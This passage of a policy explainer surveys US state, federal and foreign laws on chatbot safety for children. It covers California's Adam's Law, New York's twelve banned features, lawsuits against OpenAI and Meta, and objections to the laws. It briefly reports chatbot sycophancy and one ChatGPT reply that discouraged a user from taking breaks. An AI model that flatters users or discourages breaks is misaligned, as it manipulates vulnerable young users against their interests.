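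Providers will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also sets defaults for under-18s that only a linked parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour, and total use no more than two hours a day.

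A teenager with no linked parent keeps these defaults until 18. The time limits have no exception for a crisis, which is another reason to show a crisis line on the locked screen. The memory rule exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so OpenAI's safety summaries could continue.

If a provider determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. This condition sensibly protects a child whose father hits him, for example. But under a separate provision, a provider that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must notify a parent "if practicable", and the text does not repeat the exception for a dangerous parent. A provider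 should get legal advice before contacting a parent who may be violent.

The law also requires providers to take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of output, including expressions of romantic interest, claims to have emotions, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and praise out of proportion to the context. Another is discouraging the child from taking breaks, so a provider will need to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent replies like the one ChatGPT gave the tester whose friends were worried.

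Providers must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. An independent auditor must check their compliance by January 1, 2029, and generally every two years afterwards. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from these audits until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so the maximum for a failure affecting 10,000 children would be $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. Families can also sue, but a child who claims emotional harm must have suffered serious distress.

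Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and removes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but its own defaults, crisis rules and limits on output don't start until July 1. For those six months, neither statute will require break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors in California, although the crisis protocol for all users stays in force. Providers should keep the existing protections in place, especially since New York's second law starts the same day.

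### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on October 28, 2026. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors and for anyone whom the provider has not established to be an adult. Some of the bans, such as those on promoting suicide or producing sexual content, resemble rules that ChatGPT already has for teenagers. Others would change ordinary conversations:

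| Banned feature | A reply it could affect |
|---|---|
| Opinions framed as the chatbot's own | "I do think it was unkind of him to walk out" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You did nothing wrong" to a user who did |
| Uninvited emotional questions that go beyond answering the user | "You seem low today. What's going on?" |
| Use of personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | "Did you manage to eat lunch after what you told me yesterday?" |

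A chatbot can avoid presenting a judgement as its own opinion by rewording it, for example as "Walking out while you were upset was unkind", but sycophancy is much harder to remove.

New York's ban on using earlier information could make children less safe. Suppose a girl in Albany writes on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Wednesday asks in a new chat how to give away her guitar. An assistant that connects the two messages might recognise a warning sign. California's law allows it to keep Monday's disclosure for safety, but New York's has no such exception. The ban on uninvited emotional questions could also discourage it from asking how she is. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law, and should start with an explicit exception for safety.

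An adults-only policy does not exempt a provider from the law. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, providers can accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. Anthropic would therefore need more than the confirmation of age that Claude's users give at sign-up. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

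### Other states and Congress

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Hawaii's law and the first New York and California laws are in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All twelve states require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help, so a provider can build those two features once for the whole country.

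Other requirements vary. Five of the states cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which is broad enough to include most assistants. Connecticut bars a company from offering a companion bot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with some exceptions. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number, the provider must offer further help designed with clinical expertise.

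Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental controls. A third, from Senators Kim and Husted, would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). When New York's second law was signed in late October, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

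A federal law could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft legislation that would pre-empt them. The order exempted child-safety laws from the draft legislation but not from the task force's lawsuits. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so providers have to comply with the state laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

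### Inquiries and enforcement

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The commission issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies. The orders impose no safety duties, but the companies' answers could support later cases.

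States are already suing over chatbots before new chatbot laws take effect. Eight sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, and Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among them, and all three have chatbot laws that start in 2027. Florida had sued in June. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry. Under consumer-protection law, a company's own promises matter, so a provider that advertises parental alerts should be able to prove that they arrive.

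A court can also order design changes. On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how its platforms treat minors. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the money will fund a programme for young people's mental health. The order restricts AI chatbots and sets a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). It covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta said it would appeal.

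Meta's later settlement with 48 states, worth up to $18 billion, does not replace the order because the settlement excludes New Mexico and one other state, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. Both cases focused on social media, but they matter to chatbot providers mainly because they show that states can win large sums and product changes without a law written for the product.

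### Rules outside the United States

Two rules in the European Union's AI Act can cover general-purpose assistants, whether or not they count as companions. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2026, it also requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule specifies how an assistant should respond to a child who mentions suicide.

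Australia's online safety codes, which have applied to chatbots since March 2026, focus on the content children could see. Providers whose chatbots could produce sexual or self-harm material must assess that risk and, where it is high, use age checks or other protections. The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so it may cover an assistant that searches the web but not one that only talks to a single user. In February 2026, the UK government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

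China's internet regulator proposed the most demanding crisis rule in its December 2025 draft on human-like AI services. It would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. A person could reach a user who ignores a hotline, but a large provider would need many trained staff because of false alarms. The draft would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional company. Providers operating in China should use the final rules, which may differ.

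### Objections to the laws

The free-speech objection is strongest against rules about what a chatbot may express. New York's ban on personal opinions could apply to a harmless view about a novel, and the US Constitution also protects people's right to receive information. Supporters can reply that the states are regulating the design of a product sold to children. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI declined to treat it as protected at that early stage. Bans on encouraging self-harm should be easier to defend than the ban on opinions, and if a court strikes down one part of New York's law, the rest can survive.

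Some of the terms are also vague. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply was desirable, and juries may also struggle to decide when praise becomes "excessive". California requires reasonable measures, so one overly flattering reply is not automatically a violation, but New York's ban on sycophancy has no such qualification. Until the attorney general defines sycophancy, a provider's best evidence of good faith would be regular tests that include quarrels in which the user was wrong.

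California and New York both push providers towards checking everyone's age. A provider in California could avoid this by treating every user as a child, but few are likely to do so because adults would lose the chatbot's memory feature and face a two-hour daily limit until the provider knew they were adults. In New York, adults must also complete a check to use a chatbot without the restrictions for children, but the state protects their privacy by requiring providers to delete age-check data immediately, with limited exceptions. Under New York's interim rules, providers must also offer a method that either does not need government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them.

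Critics also doubt that lawmakers should make these choices for families. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, makes that objection to another federal bill. Parents can change California's defaults, which partly answers the objection, but this doesn't help a teenager whose parents never link an account.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat mistakes made with social media, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. It also warns that differing state laws will make compliance harder without protecting children. The states mostly agree on disclosure and crisis referral, so a provider can follow the strictest state's rules. This is harder with memory, because deleting what a user said about suicidal thoughts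 to comply with New York's rule would also remove information that could protect a child in California.
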